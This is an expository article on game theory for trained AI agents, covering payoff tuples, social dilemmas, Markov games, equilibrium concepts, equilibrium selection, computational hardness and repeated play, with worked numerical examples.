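# Non-zero-sum games among trained AI agents: equilibria, bargaining, and whether the agents cooperate or compete

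## Games that give each player its own payoff

In mathematics, a game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on the other participants' choices as well as its own. Game theorists first developed the mathematics for human players, such as card players, firms and states. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also applied it to artificial agents, which are programs that observe an environment, act in it and adjust their behaviour from experience, alongside other such programs. Examples include self-driving cars on the same road and trading programs in the same electronic market. These agents often have separate owners and separate measures of success, and what helps one may help another, hurt it, or do some of both.

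When trained AI agents can gain by working together, we can ask whether they will cooperate or compete, and how much each will get. Answering either question starts with a list of payoffs, one for each agent.

### The payoff tuple

The simplest kind of game happens once. It has players 1 to $n$, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player $i$. The players choose at the same time, and their choices together make up a joint action $a = (a_1, ..., a_n)$. Every joint action produces a payoff tuple:

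$$u(a) = (u_1(a), ..., u_n(a))$$

Player $i$ chooses only $a_i$ and tries to maximize $u_i$. It considers the other players' payoffs only to predict what they will do.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, Row's payoff comes first in each cell and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

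Players may also randomise. If Row cooperates with probability $p$ and Column, independently, with probability $q$, Row's expected payoff is $1 + 2q - p$ and Column's is $1 + 2p - q$. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. Row would benefit greatly from a higher $q$, but Column chooses $q$, so Row can raise its own expected payoff only by lowering $p$.

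### Why the numbers do not simply add up

Calling mutual cooperation the best cell because 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0 requires an assumption that is not part of the definition of a game. In the standard theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, payoffs record which gambles over outcomes a player prefers. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) includes the proof that such preferences determine the payoffs only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding any constant gives payoffs that represent the same preferences.

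If Column's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the four tuples become (2, 20), (0, 30), (3, 0) and (1, 10). Neither player has any reason to act differently, but mutual cooperation, which used to have the largest sum, now totals 22, while the cell where Column defects on a cooperating Row totals 30. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), a paper on learning agents that bargain, makes the general point that people who want a rule for choosing outcomes to be unaffected by such rescaling usually hold that one player's utility can't be compared with another's, whereas maximising the sum assumes that it can.

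One fix is to rescale every player's payoffs to the same range before adding them. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) defends this partly because it stops a player from dominating the total by reporting enormous numbers. But rescaling treats every player's range as equally important, which is itself a comparison between players. The paper acknowledges that an older objection, which it traces to the economist Lionel Robbins, applies to such comparisons in general.

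Artificial agents' rewards are numbers in a program, so they are easy to add, but the meaning of the total is less clear. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which studies agents that act on behalf of principals, recovers an agent's utility from its preferences only up to the same rescaling. Measuring welfare therefore requires a further calibration, such as tying each agent's scale to that of its principal. Welfare here means the sum of all players' payoffs. It is informative when the payoffs share a unit, such as money or items collected, and the worked examples assume that they do.

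Pareto dominance is a weaker comparison that needs no common unit. One outcome Pareto-dominates another when it is better for at least one player and worse for none. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation (2, 2) dominates mutual defection (1, 1), and rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't change that. Mutual cooperation does not dominate (3, 0), because the lone defector would get 2 instead of 3. It is therefore easier to justify calling mutual defection a bad result than calling mutual cooperation the best one.

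### From shared interests to opposed ones

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, sort multi-agent problems by how the players' payoffs relate, following the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 classification. At one end are common-interest games, in which all players always get the same payoff. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions, in which both agents get 10 if they pick the same action and 0 if they don't. The agents have nothing to compete over, but they can still fail by picking different actions.

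Zero-sum games, such as rock-paper-scissors, are at the other end. The players' payoffs always add up to zero, so no outcome Pareto-dominates any other, and with two players one's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive games, which lie in between, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. According to *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, virtually all dealings between people are of this kind. In one of its exercises, two friends both want to meet but prefer different places.

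"General-sum" puts no restriction on how the players' payoffs relate, so the class includes both extremes. Whether payoffs sum to zero depends partly on how they are scaled. Doubling one player's payoffs in rock-paper-scissors means that they no longer always sum to zero, although the players are as opposed as before. A two-player game is purely competitive when the players rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in opposite orders. "Non-zero-sum" is most useful as a name for games where one player's gain need not be another's loss.

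Mixed-motive games differ a good deal from one another. A quick way to see how, used in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), is to fix the other player's action and check which reply then has the higher payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whichever action Column is fixed to. This makes it a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. A player cooperates by giving up 1 so that the other gets 2, and competes by keeping the 1 and taking whatever the other gives. The best cell now depends on the standard of success. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium (neither player gains by changing its action alone), and it has a welfare of 2. Mutual cooperation has a welfare of 4 and is also the best cell for whichever player is worse off.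 Garrido-Merchán, using slightly different numbers with the same pattern, concludes that a designer who asks for agents that reach equilibrium has chosen the low-welfare outcome without saying so.

The stag hunt is about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

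In the stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice. Against a stag hunter, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3, so there is no incentive to betray a partner. A player may still choose hare out of doubt about what the partner will do. If Column hunts stag with probability $q$, Row expects $1 + 3q$ from stag and a certain 3 from hare, so stag is the better choice only when $q$ is above two thirds. Cooperating means hunting stag. "Competition" barely describes hunting hare, because the hare hunter gains nothing from leaving the partner alone with the stag, though the partner's payoff drops from 4 to 1. The stag hunt is not a social dilemma under the strict definition above. Du and colleagues use a looser definition, a tension between individual and collective rationality, which arguably covers it.

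In chicken, two drivers head for each other and each can dare (stay on course) or yield.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Now each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Against a driver who yields, daring pays 7 rather than 6, and against one who dares, yielding pays 2 rather than 0. Cooperation means yielding, and the drivers compete over who gets to dare. The danger is that both will. If only one dares, welfare drops slightly, from 12 to 9, but if both dare it drops to 0, an outcome that every other cell Pareto-dominates.

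### Games that unfold over time

Most agents act many times, in surroundings that their own actions change. The usual model is what the mathematician Lloyd Shapley called a stochastic game in 1953 and what researchers in machine learning mostly call a Markov game. It adds to the list of players and actions:

- a set of states that the environment can be in;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
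- a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$ for each agent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

An agent's policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. Its payoff from the whole course of play is the expected discounted return:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

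With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns 2 at every step forever has a return of 20, and one that earns 1 has a return of 10. A discount of 0.9 is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that the game ends after each step. The superscript $\pi$ stands for all the agents' policies, because each agent's return depends on all of them. The payoff tuple is now $(V_1, ..., V_n)$, and it is determined by the agents' choice of policies instead of their choice of single actions.

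The class of a Markov game depends on its reward functions and may not depend on the physics of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues use a grid world in which agents collect items, some of which take two agents to lift. If every agent gets a reward of 1 whenever anyone collects an item, the game is common-interest. With the same grid and moves, the game becomes general-sum if only the agents that took part in collecting the item get the reward. Agents may then race each other to the items.

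Agents can also conflict solely because of the states their actions lead to. In an example by Garrido-Merchán, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and neither receives a reward at that step. If both choose 0, the next state is worth 10 to the first agent and 0 to the second; any other pair of choices leads to a state worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible payoffs are (9, 0) and (0, 9), so the agents' interests are completely opposed.

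These games have no action labelled "cooperate". Du and colleagues describe how researchers have extended the idea of a social dilemma to them by treating cooperation and defection as whole patterns of learned behaviour over space and time. They add that in most mixed-motive work each agent sees only part of the state, so it may not observe what the others have done.

A payoff tuple is easy to confuse with a vector payoff, in which a single player receives several numbers at once. In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell studied games in which a player receives a vector each round, and worked out which sets of vectors that player can steer its long-run average towards, whatever the opponent does. In *Communication in Multi-Objective Games* (Röpke, 2021), every player receives its own vector. Röpke's example is a haulage firm that wants fast deliveries, low costs and low emissions. The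 firm can't maximise its payoff in any definite sense until it decides how much of one goal it would give up for another. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) starts with each agent's vector of returns, then applies a utility function to value it, and then, if somebody wants to judge the group, applies a social welfare function across agents. In an ordinary payoff tuple, the utility function has already been applied, so the first player cares only about the first number and no player has to weigh it against the second.

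### How training turns a payoff into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives its payoff as a reward, a number the environment returns after each action. The policy is a function, now usually a neural network, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training means letting the agent act, recording the rewards, and adjusting $\theta$ slightly so that actions with better consequences become more likely.

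Du and colleagues distinguish two families of methods. Value-based methods learn an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and then favour the action with the highest estimate. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, by moving $\theta$ in the direction

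$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In words: make each action the agent tries more likely, in proportion to the return that followed.

The prisoner's dilemma is small enough to do this by hand. Let Row's policy have one parameter, with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ as its probability of cooperating, and start at $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. Column cooperates a quarter of the time. Row then earns 0.5 on average when it cooperates and 1.5 when it defects. On average, the update reinforces both actions, but it reinforces defection three times as strongly. The gradient is −0.25. One step of size 1 takes $\theta$ to −0.25, so Row now cooperates about 44% of the time.

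That calculation used only Row's reward. Row's payoff, $1 + 2q - p$, depends twice as strongly on Column's behaviour as on Row's own, but $q$ depends on Column's parameters, which Row's training step doesn't change. In training, this is what it means for an agent to pursue only component $i$. The scale of the rewards matters here, though it doesn't in the theory. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes the gradient ten times as large, so the agent changes faster, although the same action is still best. The calculation also held Column's behaviour fixed. Garrido-Merchán shows that a learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem when the other agents are fixed. When they are learning too, the learner's problem changes as they change.

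"The agent maximises its component" thus describes the direction in which training pushes the policy, but the finished policy may not have reached the maximum. Albrecht and colleagues describe a test that keeps the other agents' policies fixed, computes the best possible policy against them, and checks whether it earns more. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a policy that cooperates with a steady cooperator earns exactly 1 less than it would by defecting.

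Trained agents may play poorly because training stopped too early, or because it settled on a policy that no small change would improve, although a large one would. The form of the policy can also prevent good play. For example, a policy that cannot randomise cannot play rock-paper-scissors well against an opponent that adapts. Game theorists usually assume that players know the whole game, whereas learning agents, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, typically don't know even their own reward function and only experience samples from it. Their policies consist of behaviour that was rewarded during training, so if somebody later changes the payoffs without training the agents further, that behaviour may not change to match.

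The gap between a game's payoffs and the rewards used in training may be widest for language models. Developers train these models to predict text and then on various kinds of feedback. An experimenter who wants one to play a game often just writes the payoffs into its instructions, so the model was never trained with those payoffs as its reward. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes current language models as very accommodating and not very strategic, but expects this to change because agents that resist exploitation are commercially valuable. It offers this as a general impression, without measurements.

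## Equilibrium concepts and why there are usually many equilibria

A game's payoffs alone do not determine what its players will do, so game theorists narrow the possibilities by asking which combinations of behaviour would last if every player pursued its own payoff. Their answers differ mainly in what they assume the players know about each other and how well they assume the players can coordinate.

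### Dominance

One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. It weakly dominates if it never gives less and sometimes gives more. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it always gives exactly 1 more, so a player can choose it without predicting what the other will do. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play one-shot social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, and all six defected throughout.

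Dominance can also work in steps. The same benchmark includes a small version of the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each gets it. Otherwise both get the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Naming $4 weakly dominates naming $5. If neither player will name $5, then $3 weakly dominates $4, and once $4 is eliminated, $2 dominates $3. Both players end up with $2, although they would have received $5 each if both had named $5.

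Garrido-Merchán argues that an agent that sees only its own rewards can discover the first of these steps from experience but not the later ones, which depend on how the other player reasons. That claim seems too strong when both agents are learning. Once the other agent has stopped naming $5, naming $4 tends to earn less than naming $3, and an agent can learn this from its own rewards without reasoning about the other's incentives.

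In chicken and the stag hunt, dominance rules out no actions, because each action is the best reply to something the other player might do. Tewolde and colleagues note that in most games, each player still has more than one action left after repeated elimination of dominated actions.

### Nash equilibrium

Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s strategy, which in a one-shot game is a probability for each of its actions, and let $x_{-i}$ be the strategies of everyone else. A best response to $x_{-i}$ is a strategy that gives player $i$ its highest expected payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies $x^*$ in which each is a best response to the others:

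$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } x_i$$

Because defecting is dominant, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, even though mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates it. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and moving from payoffs of (1, 1) to (2, 2) would require both players to change together.

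In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium without randomising, because whichever pair of actions the players choose, at least one of them would do better by switching. Its only equilibrium is for both players to play each action with probability one third.

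The proof treats an equilibrium as a fixed point. Take any combination of strategies and work out each player's best responses to the others. This turns one combination into a set of combinations, and an equilibrium is a combination that belongs to its own set. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that such a point exists under a few conditions, which finite games always meet:

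- Every player has at least one best response, because its expected payoff varies continuously over a closed range of probabilities and so reaches a maximum.
- A player with two equally good best responses can mix them at no cost, so the set of best responses has no gaps.
- Best responses don't jump away in the limit. If the others' strategies approach some limit, and a player's best responses approach a limit with them, that limit is also a best response.

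We can draw this argument for chicken on a square, with the probability that Row dares along one side and the probability that Column dares along an adjacent side. Row should dare when Column dares with probability below one third, and yield when that probability is above one third. At exactly one third, Row does equally well either way. Row's best responses therefore form a stepped line running across the square. Column's form a similar line between the other two sides, so the lines must cross at least once, and in chicken they cross three times.

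### Chicken, with and without a mediator

In chicken, the drivers get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Two of the equilibria are pure, meaning neither driver randomises. In each, one driver dares and the other yields, because a driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, since either driver could get 7 instead of 6 by daring.

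The remaining equilibrium is mixed. Suppose that Column dares with probability $r$. Row's expected payoffs are:

- $6(1 - r) + 2r = 6 - 4r$ from yielding;
- $7(1 - r) + 0 \cdot r = 7 - 7r$ from daring.

Row will randomise only if these are equal, which requires $r = 1/3$. By symmetry, Row must also dare with probability 1/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then $6 - 4/3 = 14/3$, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine. Row's probability of daring depends on Column's payoffs because it must make Column indifferent between its two actions.

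The crashes happen because the drivers randomise independently. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a more general concept, correlated equilibrium, which allows a mediator to draw a joint action $a$ from a known probability distribution $\sigma$ and tell each player privately which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, whatever it is told. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$:

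$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\, [u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \ge 0$$

Suppose that the mediator picks each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. Each driver then expects $(6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5$, which is better than the mixed equilibrium. To check that the drivers will obey, consider what each can infer from its own instruction:

- A driver told to dare knows that the other has been told to yield. Obeying pays 7 and yielding would pay 6.
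- A driver told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to be yielding or daring. Obeying pays $(6 + 2)/2 = 4$ and daring would pay $(7 + 0)/2 = 3.5$.

A driver told to yield does strictly better by obeying, so a mediator can recommend mutual yielding somewhat more often without giving that driver a reason to dare. Let $x$ be the probability that both yield and $y$ the probability of each outcome in which exactly one driver dares. A driver told to yield obeys as long as $6x + 2y \ge 7x$, which means $x$ can be at most $2y$. Taking $x = 1/2$ and $y = 1/4$ meets this limit exactly and gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. Garrido-Merchán confirms with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, that no correlated equilibrium of this game has higher welfare.

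| Arrangement | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Welfare | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row dares, Column yields | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Column dares, Row yields | 2 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Each dares with probability 1/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 9.33 | 1/9 |
| Mediator, three outcomes equally likely | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Mediator, best correlated equilibrium | 5.25 | 5.25 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Both yield (not an equilibrium) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

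It matters that the recommendations are private. If a coin toss visible to both drivers decided who dares, each would expect 4.5. A driver who knew the other was about to yield would dare, so with public signals the players can only use the signal to pick among the Nash equilibria, and welfare can't exceed 9.33.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium lets a player reconsider after hearing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide beforehand either to follow whatever the mediator recommends or to commit to one fixed action. The distribution $\sigma$ qualifies if no player gains by committing:

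$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'$$

The conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are easier to satisfy than those for a correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, where the mediator picks an action at random and recommends it to both players. If both follow the recommendation, they draw and get 0. A player who instead commits to one action before hearing the recommendation wins, loses and draws equally often, and so also averages 0. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the other will play rock and can win by playing paper. In games with two players and two actions each, the two concepts allow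 the same distributions.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but even this widest concept allows only mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the mediator recommends cooperation to Row with probability $m$. If Row commits to defecting, it gains exactly 1 whenever the recommendation would have been to cooperate and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is $m$. An equilibrium requires this gain to be zero or less, so $m = 0$. The same argument applies to Column. Information about the other player can't make cooperating worthwhile, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. Correlation helps in chicken because a driver's best action depends on what the other is doing, so information about the other can make yielding worthwhile.

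The calculation also applies to players who are approximately in equilibrium. If neither can gain more than 0.05 per round by always defecting, then neither cooperates in more than 5% of rounds. This matters for trained agents because, as a later section explains, broad classes of learning rules lead average play towards coarse correlated equilibria.

### Commitment, threats and memory

A Nash equilibrium treats the others' strategies as fixed while one player considers a change. This is wrong when one player visibly moves first, because the other will react to the move. A Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, allows for the reaction. The leader commits to a strategy $x_1$, the follower sees it and plays a best response $b(x_1)$, and the leader chooses

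$$x_1 \in \arg\max_{x}\; u_1(x, b(x))$$

In chicken, a leader who commits to daring gets 7, because the follower would then rather swerve and get 2 than crash. Commitment therefore selects one of the two pure equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, commitment to a fixed action or probability doesn't change the outcome. The follower defects even if the leader commits to cooperating, fully or with some probability, so the leader does best by defecting. To get cooperation, the leader would have to commit to a rule that makes its action depend on the follower's.

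The commitment also has to be credible, and Garrido-Merchán points out that an AI agent that somebody can retrain isn't really committed.

In games with several moves, a Nash equilibrium can also depend on a threat that isn't credible. Suppose that Row moves first in chicken and Column sees the move before choosing. Column plans to dare whatever Row does. Row's best response is to yield, for 2 instead of 0, and Column gets 7, its highest possible payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, and Column never has to carry out its threat because Row yields. If Row did dare, however, Column would get 0 by daring and 2 by yielding, so it would not want to carry out the threat.

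Subgame perfect equilibrium, introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to be best responses from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone follows those strategies. We can find it by working backwards from the last move. Column would yield if Row dared and dare if Row yielded, so Row gets 7 by daring and 2 by yielding, and therefore dares.

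Albrecht and colleagues raise a related difficulty for learning agents. A temporary disturbance can put the agents in a situation that never arises in their equilibrium, and an ordinary equilibrium does not specify how to return. A trained policy will still produce some action there, but if the agents rarely visited such situations in training, the rewards will have had little effect on that action.

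Subgame perfection leaves another problem, which is that strategies may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent has already gone through one of 1,048,576 possible histories after ten steps. A Markov perfect equilibrium keeps the requirement of best responses from everywhere but restricts the equilibrium strategies to the current state of the environment. For every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$:

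$$V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s)$$

Restricting strategies to depend only on the current state makes them small enough to write down, and it suits agents whose policies take only that state as input. It also leaves the agents with no memory beyond the current state. If the same two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever and the environment has only one state, a Markov policy is just a fixed probability of cooperating. Nothing a player does today changes how the other behaves tomorrow, so both defect in the only Markov perfect equilibrium. Each then gets half the return of permanent cooperation.

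Whether Markov policies can sustain cooperation in equilibrium depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state includes the previous joint action, a Markov policy can punish defection, and cooperation may become an equilibrium. In repeated games, strategies that depend on history can support a great many equilibrium outcomes, as the folk theorems in the next section show.

### Choosing among equilibria

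Even without repetition, the number of equilibria grows quickly when games are combined. If two drivers play chicken at each of ten separate junctions, and their payoffs add up across junctions, each junction has two pure equilibria. The combined game then has 2^10, or 1,024. These equilibria divide the payoffs in very different ways, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

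The stag hunt shows that agents can have trouble even when they agree on which equilibrium is best. Hunting stag together pays 4 each and hunting hare pays 3 regardless of the other, while a lone stag hunter gets 1. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. (In a third, each hunts stag with probability 2/3 and expects 3.) The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, which means that every player prefers it to the other equilibria. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, a term from the work of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. To compare the two, multiply together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave the equilibrium:

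- Leaving the stag equilibrium costs each player $4 - 3 = 1$, and the product is 1.
- Leaving the hare equilibrium costs each player $3 - 1 = 2$, and the product is 4.

The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action also has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Here, that payoff is 2.5 for stag and 3 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant.

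We should expect the stag equilibrium rather than the hare one if each player is confident that the other also sees that stag is better for both. But an agent at the start of training has no grounds for such confidence, because its partner is acting more or less at random. Albrecht and colleagues explain how this leads both agents to hunt hare more often, which makes hunting stag even less rewarding.

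Garrido-Merchán calculates the long-run behaviour of a simple rule in which players revise their actions one at a time and usually, but not always, choose the better reply. With a lot of noise in these choices, the pair spends 26% of its time hunting stag together and 43% hunting hare together. With less noise the figures are 12% and 85%, and with very little noise the pair hunts hare 99.995% of the time. More training would not change this, because the figures already describe the rule's long-run behaviour. The calculation applies only to this rule, and agents that start out optimistic about their partners, or that forgive early failures, may do better.

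*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) separates two reasons for not cooperating. Greed is the hope of doing better by defecting than by mutual cooperation, and fear is the worry about being the only one to cooperate. The stag hunt has only fear, chicken has only greed, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. The distinction helps predict when talking will help. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by lying about its plans, and an announcement such as "I will hunt stag" is fairly believable. In chicken, both drivers can announce that they will dare, because they know what the equilibria are but disagree about which to play.

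Such a disagreement can leave the players outside every equilibrium. Suppose that Row aims for the equilibrium in which Row dares, and Column for the one in which Column dares. Both then dare, and they crash. If each instead aims for the equilibrium that favours the other, both yield, which is good for them but isn't an equilibrium either. In the stag hunt, a mismatch leaves one player with a payoff of 1. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. All the equilibria of a given game have the same value, and one player's strategy from one equilibrium combined with the other player's strategy from another is also an equilibrium, so the players don't have to agree in advance.

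This problem matters in practice when different people train agents separately. Suppose that each training run of chicken settles on one of the two pure equilibria with equal probability, and someone then pairs a Row agent from one run with a Column agent from another. An agent averages 4.5 with its partner from the same run, but across runs all four outcomes are equally likely, and the average falls to $(0 + 6 + 7 + 2)/4 = 3.75$. Testing an agent only with its training partner would not reveal this weakness. For cooperative tasks, Garrido-Merchán recommends testing agents with partners from other runs, which exposes conventions that a pair implicitly adopted during training.

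Adding a requirement can narrow the choice, for instance that the equilibrium not be Pareto-dominated or that it have the highest welfare. In the stag hunt, either requirement selects the stag equilibrium. In chicken, neither requirement decides between the two pure equilibria, because they have the same welfare and neither dominates the other. Choosing between them means deciding how to divide the gains, which theories of bargaining address.

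### How hard equilibria are to find

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no quick way of finding one. Finding one is probably hard in general, because the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class called PPAD. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved this in 2006 for games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two.

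A typical PPAD problem concerns an enormous collection of one-way paths. A small program computes which point comes before any given point and which comes after. You have the start of one path and must find its end, or an end of any other path. An answer always exists, but the only obvious method is to follow the path, which may take exponentially many steps. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for such problems or proved that none exists. Finding an equilibrium with a particular desirable property can be harder. Albrecht and colleagues list several such problems that are NP-hard, including finding a Nash equilibrium that isn't Pareto-dominated or one that reaches a given level of welfare.

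Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute. The unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(a)$, and each condition for obedience is linear because it sums these probabilities multiplied by known payoffs. A linear program can therefore find a correlated equilibrium, even one with the highest welfare, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The same is true of coarse correlated equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so the conditions multiply one player's probabilities by another's and are no longer linear. The payoff table itself can be very large, since ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

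Computing the best strategy for a Stackelberg leader is also easy with two players, because it takes one linear program for each of the follower's actions. It becomes NP-hard with three or more players, or when the leader doesn't know what type of follower it faces.

Equilibria are harder to compute in Markov games than in one-shot games. In a stationary equilibrium, policies depend only on the current state and don't change over time. According to results that Garrido-Merchán attributes to Daskalakis and co-workers (2023), finding even an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard with just two players who take turns. The problem stays hard for stationary coarse correlated equilibria, although coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games. The hardness proof is unconditional if the equilibrium must prevent players from gaining by deviating from any state, but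 it relies on a further conjecture if this requirement applies only from the start of the game. Efficient algorithms can find coarse correlated equilibria whose policies may change over time, but agents then need a shared source of randomness when they act.

These results limit what training can be expected to do. A training method that quickly brought agents to a Nash equilibrium in every game would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria in any game, and such an algorithm probably does not exist. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is unlikely to avoid this difficulty. But the results concern the worst case, and many games are easy. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, agents can find mutual defection with a simple method, because each agent's rewards favour defection from the start.

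Anyone who claims that trained agents are at equilibrium in a complicated game has to show it. The test from the previous section measures how much one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs fixed. In practice this gain is rarely zero, so researchers accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than some small amount $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma counts as an approximate equilibrium, since a defector gains exactly 1.

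A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't mean that payoffs are close to those of a true equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the following game:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is A with C, which gives each player 100. At B with D, each player gets 1, and Row would lose by switching while Column would gain only 1. That gain would still be 1 if the two 100s were replaced with a million, so you can't tell from the possible gains from deviating how much the players are missing.

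## Repeated play and retaliation

A player that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma never meets the other player again. If the same two players are likely to meet again, each can base its later actions on what the other does now, so a player that defects may lose more in later rounds than it gains in this one.

### When cooperation pays

If the players play another round with probability $\delta$ after each one, they expect to play $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds in total, and $\delta$ affects their expected payoffs as a discount factor would. In *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) consider this probability the more natural interpretation of $\delta$ for artificial agents, because a machine can always break down, while it is doubtful that it should value the future as people do.

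The simplest retaliating strategy is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. If Column uses it, Row can cooperate throughout and expect $2/(1-\delta)$. Or Row can defect now for 3, after which it can get at most 1 per round. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

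With $\delta = 0.9$, Row expects 20 from cooperating and 12 from defecting. With $\delta = 0.25$, Row expects 2.67 from cooperating and 3.33 from defecting. Defecting gains Row 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so the threshold is $\delta = 1/2$, where the players expect exactly one more round. The threshold changes with the payoffs. In Burkov and Chaib-draa's version, mutual defection gives each player 0 instead of 1, which makes the punishment harsher, so a $\delta$ of 1/3 is enough to sustain cooperation.

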